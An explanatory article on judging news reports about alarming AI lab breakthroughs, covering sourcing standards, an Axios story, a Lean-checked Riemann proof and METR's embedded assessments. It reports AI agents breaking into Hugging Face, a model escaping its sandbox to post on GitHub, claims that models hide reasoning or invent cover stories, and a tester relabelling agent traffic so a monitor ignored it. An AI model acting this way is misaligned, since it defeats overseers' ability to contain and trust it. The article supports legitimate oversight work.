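# Reports of alarming breakthroughs at AI labs, and how to weigh them

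## What these reports claim and why outsiders struggle to check them

Reports of alarming breakthroughs at AI labs are news stories that a company has built an AI system so capable, or so hard to control, that it frightened some of the people working on it. Most rely on anonymous current or former employees. Companies have occasionally confirmed such stories within hours, but others remain unsettled years later because the evidence needed to settle them has never left the company.

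### Labs, models and the people who test them

These reports concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program that answers questions, writes code or works through a long task by itself. It exists for some time before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, when engineers keep it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, when the company uses it under close monitoring; and external deployment, when outsiders can use it. An internal model is one that the lab has trained, and may already rely on, but has not released.

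Some researchers use the term more broadly. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it by the work a model does, so a model sold to the public also counts if the lab uses it to generate training data or maintain its core systems. The narrower sense is more useful for news reports, which are hard to check because outsiders cannot access the model.

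Safety staff are the employees who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or try to make them safer. They usually work to a safety framework, the lab's written policy on which abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared parts capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) and conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The law has begun to shape these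 policies too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

When a lab releases a model, it normally also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, abilities and known faults. Readers of a leak about an internal model therefore usually have no system card to compare it with.

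### Why the best model is usually out of public reach

The gap exists mostly because testing takes time. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say it lasts weeks or months, while companies run safety tests, evaluate the model and repeatedly adjust it. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

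Governments can also delay outsiders' access to a model. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

Labs also have a commercial reason to keep some models to themselves. A model that speeds up research is worth most to a lab while no competitor has it, and Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts from this reasoning that some important systems may never be released. That forecast is based on incentives, and labs also have an obvious incentive to release their models, since they depend on selling access to them.

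A less visible gap comes from computing power. Many models do better when they use more computation on each question, so a lab that uses far more of it internally may get better results from a model than a paying customer would. Two people could then give honest but quite different descriptions of the same model.

### The cases people remember

The best-known episodes run from 2019 to November 2026:

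- February 2019: OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then published it that November.
- June 2022: Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, went public with his belief that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google denied.
- November 2023: Reuters, in a story that TechCentral carried, reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, linked to a project called Q*, before the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.
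- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that one of its models was behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- August 2026: OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
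- September 2026: OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal story that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the same day.
- November 2026: Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios, from more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released.

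These reports came from different kinds of sources. In 2019, and again in July and August 2026, the company itself announced the news. Lemoine spoke under his own name. Only the stories of 2023 and November 2026 depend mainly on insiders whom the reader cannot identify. The company announcements are included because they give some idea of what a true report looks like. The list is a poor basis for estimating how often such reports are true, because it includes only cases that became famous.

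### Three claims in one story

The typical report combines three claims. The capability claim is about what the model can do. The alarm claim is that staff were worried, with some account of who they were and whom they told. The consequence claim is that the worry caused something, such as a firing or a cancelled release. Each claim depends on what different people know, though the three sound like a single fact when reported together. A researcher who ran a test knows the result but may have no idea who complained about it. Someone who signed a letter of complaint knows that the letter exists. Only the board knows why it acted as it did, and its members may not agree on the reason.

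Each claim can be true while the next is false. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The capability was real, but the people best placed to be alarmed by it were not alarmed enough to act. Others at the company may have worried more, but a newspaper that inferred general alarm from the agents' behaviour would have been guessing.

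A report can also be right that staff are worried but wrong about what the lab will do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold. A hypothetical leak that week might have claimed that Astra was a dangerous hacker, that the safety staff were worried, and that OpenAI would therefore never release it. The first claim would have been correct, since OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September. The second might well have been true too. The third would have been wrong, because OpenAI announced the rating together with stronger safeguards for the model's release.

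A report can describe a real consequence but give the wrong cause. A reader who saw only that GPT-5.6 was released slowly might have attributed this to an internal revolt, when the US government had requested it. An employee's alarm can also be sincere even if the claim behind it is false. The Google engineer who said LaMDA was sentient was sincerely concerned, but few experts accepted his claim.

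The claims are worth assessing separately because their probabilities multiply. If each of the three has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the whole story has a chance of only about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which makes it more likely false than true.

### Four obstacles to checking

The most basic obstacle is that the model is private. If a newspaper reports that a public model can solve a certain kind of problem, any sceptic with an account can test the claim. With an internal model, the sceptic has to wait for a release, and even then a test may not settle the matter, because the released model may be a smaller or retrained version of the one in the story. Charnock and colleagues list the relation between internal and public models first among the things developers should disclose, which suggests that outsiders can't count on knowing it.

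Written records would be the next best evidence, but the labs keep those confidential too. Reuters was unable to see the letter at the centre of its 2023 story. Regulators now get somewhat more information than reporters do. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, and the European code calls for a description of how the developer has used a model. Neither specifies what the public should learn about internal use, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Some other rules apply only to models that outsiders can use, or exempt research without clearly defining where research ends.

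Labs have both good and bad reasons for secrecy. A detailed disclosure could reveal a lab's research plan to competitors or show attackers how to get around its safeguards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) acknowledges that transparency sometimes reduces security, and asks labs to publish how they make decisions about risk without publishing everything about the models. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties. That seems a sensible way to supervise a lab, but it would do little to help a newspaper reader find out whether a particular test described by one anonymous person took place.

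Sources risk their jobs by talking. One source for the Reuters story asked for anonymity because the company had not authorised that person to speak. Anonymity protects sources, but it also keeps readers from asking the most useful question, which is whether the source ran the test, read the letter, or heard about both from someone else. It tends to make reports less precise too. If only eight people saw a result, an exact description would narrow the source to those eight, so a careful reporter will leave out the details. A vague report may therefore mean that the reporter was being careful or that the source had no exact details to give, and the two look alike from outside. METR argues for much stronger protection of whistleblowers, partly so that the public can have some assurance that labs keep to their own policies.

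Finally, the company may decline to comment or may answer only part of the story. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters in 2023, though a spokesperson described an internal message to staff about the coverage and added that the message neither confirmed nor denied its accuracy. Partial denials need close reading, because a company that denies that a letter led to a firing has not denied that the letter existed. When Mills asked about models too dangerous to release, an OpenAI spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow releases, which is consistent with the story but also with a much more ordinary explanation. Silence is weak evidence in either direction, since a lab may say nothing because it has something to hide or because it is tired of rumours.

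### Why the question matters now

The claim that a lab has a powerful secret model is harder to treat as exotic than it was in 2023, because unreleased models have since produced results publicly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Mills, Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. Outsiders can check the proof without access to that model, so the first obstacle doesn't apply here. But mathematical results are unusually easy to check in this way, and the proof is evidence only of the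 model's capability, so it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the same model misleads its testers.

The Hugging Face break-in was a less welcome public result. The agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing firm. The 27 June warning became public two months later, on 26 August, in a report from OpenAI itself.

Labs have begun to acknowledge holding models back. Axios reported that, the day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns voiced by the company's own researchers. It is now on the record that a company has held back an internal model after safety staff objected,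 so the next such story deserves a higher starting probability. That higher probability does not extend to the story's details, and people will also be more likely to believe a false report after several true ones in the same year.

Anyone weighing a new report can start by separating the three claims, since the evidence for each will differ. The next step is to ask how each source could know and whether any two sources got their information from the same place. The reader can then check each claim against any evidence from outside the company, before considering the motives of insiders, companies and reporters, and the concerns that never get published. The last step is to combine what remains into a rough probability.

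## How to take a report apart and grade its sources

Mills's Axios story of 24 November 2026 is a good one to practice on. It cites more than two dozen sources and quotes both companies, but it contains no test results or documents, so its value depends almost entirely on how trustworthy those sources are.

### Find the original report

Many readers will have seen the story in another outlet's words, which were often stronger than the original's. Axios wrote that the companies "have struggled" to make their best internal models safe enough for the public. About six hours later, TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) said "they've been unable to do so". Axios had described models "showing less of their work" and sometimes hiding it. TMZ concluded that it was "impossible to know" what they were thinking. TMZ also called the worried employees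 "industry leaders" in its last line and left out both companies' replies.

Two days later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) strengthened a different claim. Axios had reported that staff feared executives would choose profits over safety. The Ukrainian article said staff "accuse management" of putting the technology race first, which turned a worry about the future into an accusation about the present. It also mixed Axios's findings with September remarks by Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, and background on earlier incidents, so a reader can't easily tell which statements came from Axios's sources.

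Headlines stray further from the original reporting than the text does, and this includes Axios's own. The heading on the page reads "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". In the title that search engines and social media display, employees fear that the models are "too unsafe to release". The article doesn't support "ever" as the insiders' shared view, since some of them thought the problem could be fixed. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combined the two headlines into a stronger one, although the extract below it is almost word for word.

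The headline of Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks. The words don't come from Axios. The most likely source is a social media post by an outlet called The Tennessee Holler, which Raw Story quotes further down. The same page quotes a senator, Brian Schatz, calling the alarm "nearly universal". Schatz may have meant alarm about AI in general, but a reader who took the quote as a summary of the story would think the alarm was much more widespread than "many employees" suggests.

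None of these four pages has its own source inside the labs, so someone who has read all of them and the Axios story has still read only one report. A rewrite adds evidence only if the second newsroom does its own checking. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) requires staff who want to use another outlet's anonymous material to first try to get it on the record or at least confirm it through their own reporting. They must also credit the outlet and repeat its description of the source. A story with the phrase "AP has confirmed" therefore adds some evidence to the Axios report, while one with only "Axios reports" adds none.

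The original can change as well. Mills first wrote on the Axios page that an OpenAI model had helped to produce "solutions to hundreds of math proofs", which makes little sense. About nine hours later, the page read "proofs for hundreds of math problems", with no note of the change. Mills also wrote at first that debate among staff had "centered around" whether to train new models at all. In the later version, there had only "been debate" about it. These are small edits, but anyone who relies on exact wording should save a copy and note the time.

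### List the claims

The next step is to list every factual claim in the original, one per line. Forecasts, such as the suggestion that safety problems could slow the AI boom, don't belong on the list. They may turn out to be right, but no source could have witnessed them.

Some phrases contain more than one claim. Axios reported that internal models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in tests. Evidence that containment is difficult may be easy to find, but showing that it is impossible would take a different kind of evidence. Words of quantity need the same care, because "many employees" could mean thirty people or half the research staff, and the story gives no number.

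For each claim, the reader then notes how many sources support it, whether they saw what they describe or heard about it from others, whether the reporter saw a document, and how the company replied.

The number of sources matters only when it is tied to a specific claim, which makes the Axios story weaker than it looks. Its "more than two dozen" sources are people "familiar with the internal debates", which could include both participants and people who only heard about the debates secondhand. Further down, the attribution changes to "sources said", "multiple frontier AI company employees" or "one researcher". Some of the sources worked at neither company. The statement that researchers have found no technical way to control the most advanced models has no attribution of its own.

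One sentence, about models that hide their reasoning, opens with "Researchers say" and ends with "sources say". This may be an editing slip, or the sources may have been passing on what researchers had told them, which would make the claim hearsay.

A document is better evidence than a memory because it records the wording and the date. But a reporter who has read a memo is a much better source on it than one who has only heard it described, and stories do not always make clear which happened. AP requires its reporters to explain, as far as they can, how they obtained any document central to a story. The Axios story mentions no internal document.

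### What newsroom rules tell a reader

An unnamed source is normally anonymous only to the public. At AP, a news manager must know who the source is and approve the material before an editor can use it. AP allows anonymous material on three conditions: it is vital to the report and is information, not opinion or speculation; the source will give it only anonymously; and the source is reliable and in a position to know directly. AP routinely requires more than one source and holds stories while reporters look for others, unless the source is an authoritative figure whose account is so detailed that its accuracy isn't in question. *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, AP's guide to the same policy, requires the extra source to be independent.

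Other large newsrooms have similar rules. Under the Washington Post's policy, which Accountable Journalism reproduces, reporters look for at least two sources who are independent of each other, preferably with first-hand knowledge. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. Reuters runs a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge. It also forbids journalists to write "sources" when they have only one, so the word in a Reuters story should mean at least two.

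A reader can check a story against these rules. AP would require the story to say why its sources wanted anonymity, but Mills gives no reason when introducing them. AP's bar on anonymous opinion would probably also have kept out the best quotation in the piece, in which an unnamed researcher predicts that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Because the researcher is unnamed, a wrong prediction wouldn't hurt their reputation. But insiders can properly report that staff hold such opinions, because that is a fact.

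A source who speaks "on background" lets a newsroom publish the information under agreed conditions, usually that it gives a job description instead of a name. Company spokespeople ask for these terms as well as dissidents, so "a person familiar with the matter" may be a company spokesperson. Officials also brief groups of reporters on background, a practice AP tells its staff to resist, so three outlets that publish the same anonymous claim on the same afternoon may have got it from the same briefing.

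Sourcing rules make a careful newsroom's anonymous claims more likely to be true, but they cannot make any one of them certain. In November 2022, AP wrongly reported, on the word of one unnamed US intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. AP's policy called for a second source but allowed exceptions case by case, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile strike error*. A senior manager said he hadn't known that the source was behind this particular story.

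### Why ten sources can count as one

Sources are independent when they did not get their information from one another or from the same third person. Most of the value of having several sources depends on their independence.

Readers can calculate the effect with a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and each first-hand witness has a likelihood ratio of 3. One witness raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. A second, independent witness raises them to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent, and ten independent witnesses would make the claim almost certain. But if ten more people heard the story only from the first witness, the probability stays at about 43 per cent, because if that witness was mistaken, so are the other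 ten. They help to show that the first witness told the story, but a reader who counts them as independent witnesses will badly overestimate the chance that it is true.

Each retelling can also lose or distort information. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services use human informants, treats reliability as the share of information that survives a transmission, and multiplies the reliabilities of the sources in a chain. If a source with a reliability of 0.9 repeats a claim from one with a reliability of 0.5, the result is 0.45, so a rumour doesn't become more reliable when a very trustworthy person repeats it.

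Independent agreement can be strong evidence even when each source is weak, as a thought experiment in *From Unreliable Sources* shows. An analyst asks an informant for a seven-digit number that the informant can't remember, and gets a guess. A second informant, who has had no contact with the first, guesses the same number. The chance of an accidental match is one in ten million. Once the analyst has ruled out a common origin, such as a taxi firm's number that both informants happen to know, the match is strong evidence that the number is right.

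The example also shows why detail matters. Two people could easily agree by chance that "staff are worried" at an AI lab. If they separately name the same test, score and week, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both may have read the same memo.

Lab employees are often independent sources on one question but not on another. If twelve of them have read the same internal evaluation, they count as twelve sources on its contents but only one on whether the evaluators ran the test properly. The same is probably true of the Axios sources. People at two rival companies are unlikely to have got all their impressions of a debate from one colleague, so the number of sources is good support for the claim that a debate exists. The claim about hidden reasoning could rest on one or two internal evaluations that many people had heard about, so a cautious reader would treat it as having only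 one or two sources.

### Read the company's reply

A company's reply also needs to be checked against the list of claims, because a confirmation usually covers only one or two of them. OpenAI confirmed that the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was off, but it did not confirm every detail of the model's behaviour in the original report.

A flat denial from a named spokesperson counts against a claim, since a document that later proved the denial false would embarrass the company and perhaps expose it to legal action. A reader can check whether the company denied the claim in the story or only a larger one. For example, "None of our models is out of control" could be true even if a model had escaped from a test twice.

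A partial denial makes the claims it names less likely, but it isn't an admission of the others, because the spokesperson may not have known about them or the lawyers may have cut the answer short. A refusal to comment barely changes the probability of any claim. AP reporters must not write that someone declined to comment if the story already quotes that person anonymously, so an official who "declined to comment" in an AP story shouldn't be one of its anonymous sources. Other outlets may not have this rule.

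Many replies fit none of these types because they address the subject but not the claim, as both replies to Axios did. OpenAI talked about its new safety requirements without accepting or disputing that staff thought its models unreleasable. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which sounds like an answer to one of the proposals in the story, to reserve future models for internal use, and suggests that the company took the proposal seriously enough to argue with it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned delays to pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security. This last statement confirms a fact close to the story's main claim, but the spokesperson didn't say whether the delays had anything to do with the unnamed employees' fears.

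### Grade each claim

Many intelligence services record how far they trust a report using the Admiralty code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. The code assigns each piece of information a letter that grades its source and a number that grades its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
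|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent. A trusted source can pass on something improbable (A5), and a known liar can say something that others have confirmed (E1). F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know, not that the source is unreliable or the claim improbable.

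Analysts tend to match the two grades, pairing A with 1 and B with 2. *From Unreliable Sources* cites research in which most sources reportedly get B2, a grade that sounds positive without committing the analyst to much. In a 1975 experiment, US army captains interpreted the grades inconsistently or ambiguously about a third of the time. The code also doesn't distinguish a witness from someone repeating a witness. HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)* describes a British scheme that handles this better, with one grade for information the source knows personally and another for information the source doesn't know personally but that something else corroborates.

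The letters need adapting for news stories, because a strict analyst would give every unnamed source an F. In the table below, B is for a company speaking on the record about its own actions. C is for unnamed insiders describing things that people in their position would normally know, when an established newsroom has vouched for them. F is for claims where the story doesn't make clear how the sources know. The grades are judgements, and another careful reader might move several of them by a step.

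| Claim in the Axios story | Who stands behind it | Other evidence and company replies | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Unnamed sources | An unreleased Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis; neither company disputed the claim | C2 |
| Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released | More than two dozen people familiar with the debates; no count of those who hold the view | Neither company disputed it; Anthropic's alignment lead had voiced a related worry in public | C3 |
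| The models are difficult to contain in internal tests | Unnamed sources; no test described | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in; Anthropic later reported similar cases | F1 |
| The models are impossible to contain or control | The same sources | No outside support; the replies don't address it | F6 |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent cover stories | Researchers, possibly at second hand | No test or figure; the replies don't address it | F3 |
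| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, or to stop training new ones | Sources inside and outside both companies | Anthropic's reply argues with the internal-only idea | C2 |
| Employees fear that executives will choose profits over safety | Researchers and employees, on their own fears | Anthropic says it may hold back even at a cost | C2 |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security | Anthropic's spokesperson | No second source | B2 |

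The claim in the story's opening sentence gets only a C3 because of the word "many". An insider can reliably describe a private opinion or arguments with colleagues, but is a poor source on how opinion divides across a whole company. "Some employees" would have earned at least a C2, since Anthropic's alignment lead had written under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was writing about speed, though, not about whether any particular model can ever be released.

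The grade for employees' fear that executives will put profits first applies only to whether employees have that fear. They know what they are afraid of, but the fear rests on a prediction about executives, and the sources' sincerity does little to show that the prediction is right.

F1 and F6 come from the two halves of a single phrase, "difficult, if not impossible." The companies' own disclosures confirm that models have got out of test environments, so it hardly matters that the reader can't assess Axios's sources for that claim. Those disclosures don't show that containment is impossible, and a single grade for the whole phrase would have made the second claim look as credible as the first. Better sourcing could strengthen the claim about hidden reasoning more than any other. One employee who had run a test and could give its name, date and result would add more than another twenty people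 familiar with the debates.

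## How to check the claimed advance

The Axios claim that both labs hold powerful unreleased models got a higher grade than its sourcing alone would justify, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out four days earlier and outsiders could check it. Most capability claims have no such support on the day they are published. The table ranks the kinds of evidence that may appear later, starting with the kind that requires the least trust in the lab.

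| Rank | Evidence | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An output that anyone can check | Which model produced it, at what cost and with how much human help |
| 2 | A later public release | That the released model resembles the one in the story |
| 3 | An outside evaluator with inside access | The evaluator's judgement, and whatever the lab withheld |
| 4 | The lab's own published measurements | The choice of test, the scoring and the wording |
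| 5 | A demonstration to a journalist | The choice of task, and the number of failed tries beforehand |
| 6 | A remark by an executive | Nearly everything |

The order suits most claims but not all. For example, a public release can't show how fast a lab's research is moving, so an evaluator who has seen internal data is a better source on that.

### What the Riemann proof settles

Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis turn up every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's came as a four-page note and a mass of Lean code, with no paper for mathematicians to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The certification rests on four checks:

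1. The statement is the right one. A flawless proof of a slightly different statement would be worthless, so the checkers used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. The community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem in Alpöge's code.
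4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, given standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one. All of them worked from an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate set of checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but ordinary programs, not Claude, decided whether each step was valid. The scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the work.

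So the proof is correct, and nobody has to trust Anthropic about that. The claim about the model is a little less secure, because a Lean file doesn't prove who or what wrote it. The evidence for Claude's part is Alpöge's own account, and the evidence that it was an unreleased version is Mills's reporting. The size of the code makes Alpöge's account easy to believe, since a person writing a hundred lines a day would need about 465 years to write 17 million.

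It is harder to say how much Alpöge contributed. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This shows that an expert and a model could do it together, but not that the model would have succeeded with a less able partner or alone.

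The number of failed attempts and the cost of the computing also matter, because neither is visible in the result itself. A model that solves one famous problem out of fifty it tried is different from one that solves the only problem it tried, though the two proofs could be identical. A model that needs a data centre for a month is also much less worrying than one that could do the same work overnight on rented machines.

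People don't fully understand the proof yet either. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide to it was 265 pages long and still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Mathematicians could be certain the result was true well before they could explain why, so they could not yet say how original the model's ideas were.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that the model behind it is dangerous. Lean checks every step automatically, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep going without anyone's help. Breaking into a computer is somewhat similar, since the intruder usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. Designing a pathogen is different because the results come from slow laboratory work. The proof therefore doesn't show that the model could succeed at tasks without fast, automatic feedback.

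### Waiting for a release

Few leaks concern something as easy to check as a theorem. The next best test is a public release, which lets thousands of people with no stake in the story try the model, as they could with o1 after the Q* story. A reader loses little by waiting for a release, but it may never come. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't try the model that the Wall Street Journal's sources described.

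Even after a release, the lab still has far more computing power than its customers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a guess by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, that the gap is something like 10,000-fold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Even if the gap is only 100-fold, a customer's failure to reproduce a result wouldn't show that the leak was false.

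Measurements of public models are also less exact than headlines suggest. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to guess how long a person would take. A leaked claim that an internal model was "twice as capable" as Opus 4.6 would describe a difference well within that interval.

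### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on claims about the speed of a lab's research comes from METR. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

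*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary by Bot Mutiny, reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

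METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

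Mowshowitz writes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which made that argument hard to sustain. An insider who said in September that research had sped up sharply would have been right, even though a sceptic who could see only the released models would have had good reason to disagree.

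METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) does not explain it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Researchers described only "signs of life". A story claiming in October that Claude was building its successor alone would have gone well beyond what METR found.

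Readers can check the 1.9 more easily than the 80 per cent. The benchmark scores are still public, so outsiders can argue about the 1.9. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's reasons for naming AI as the cause were also redacted, so the 80 per cent is for now an informed opinion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

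METR also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged, too, that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. These facts don't give a strong reason to doubt the main estimate, but METR had to stay on good terms with the company it was judging, so its criticisms may be milder than they would otherwise have been.

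### Assessors who stay

METR's team were embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In the first such arrangement, in March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitor ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure, and testing a released model could not have revealed it.

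*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes that case and a less satisfactory one. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

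Both companies have since set up longer arrangements, on different terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with employee-like access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| What the company may do to a report | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

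The terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR works at both companies, so two METR reports that reach the same conclusion about them are not fully independent.

Charnock and colleagues, who wrote before these announcements, recommend more than either company has promised. They want assessors to work continuously, see what an employee in a comparable job would see, and get a reason whenever the lab refuses a request. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The lab could redact sensitive information, narrowly defined, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious problems that remained unresolved would go to the board or another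 oversight body.

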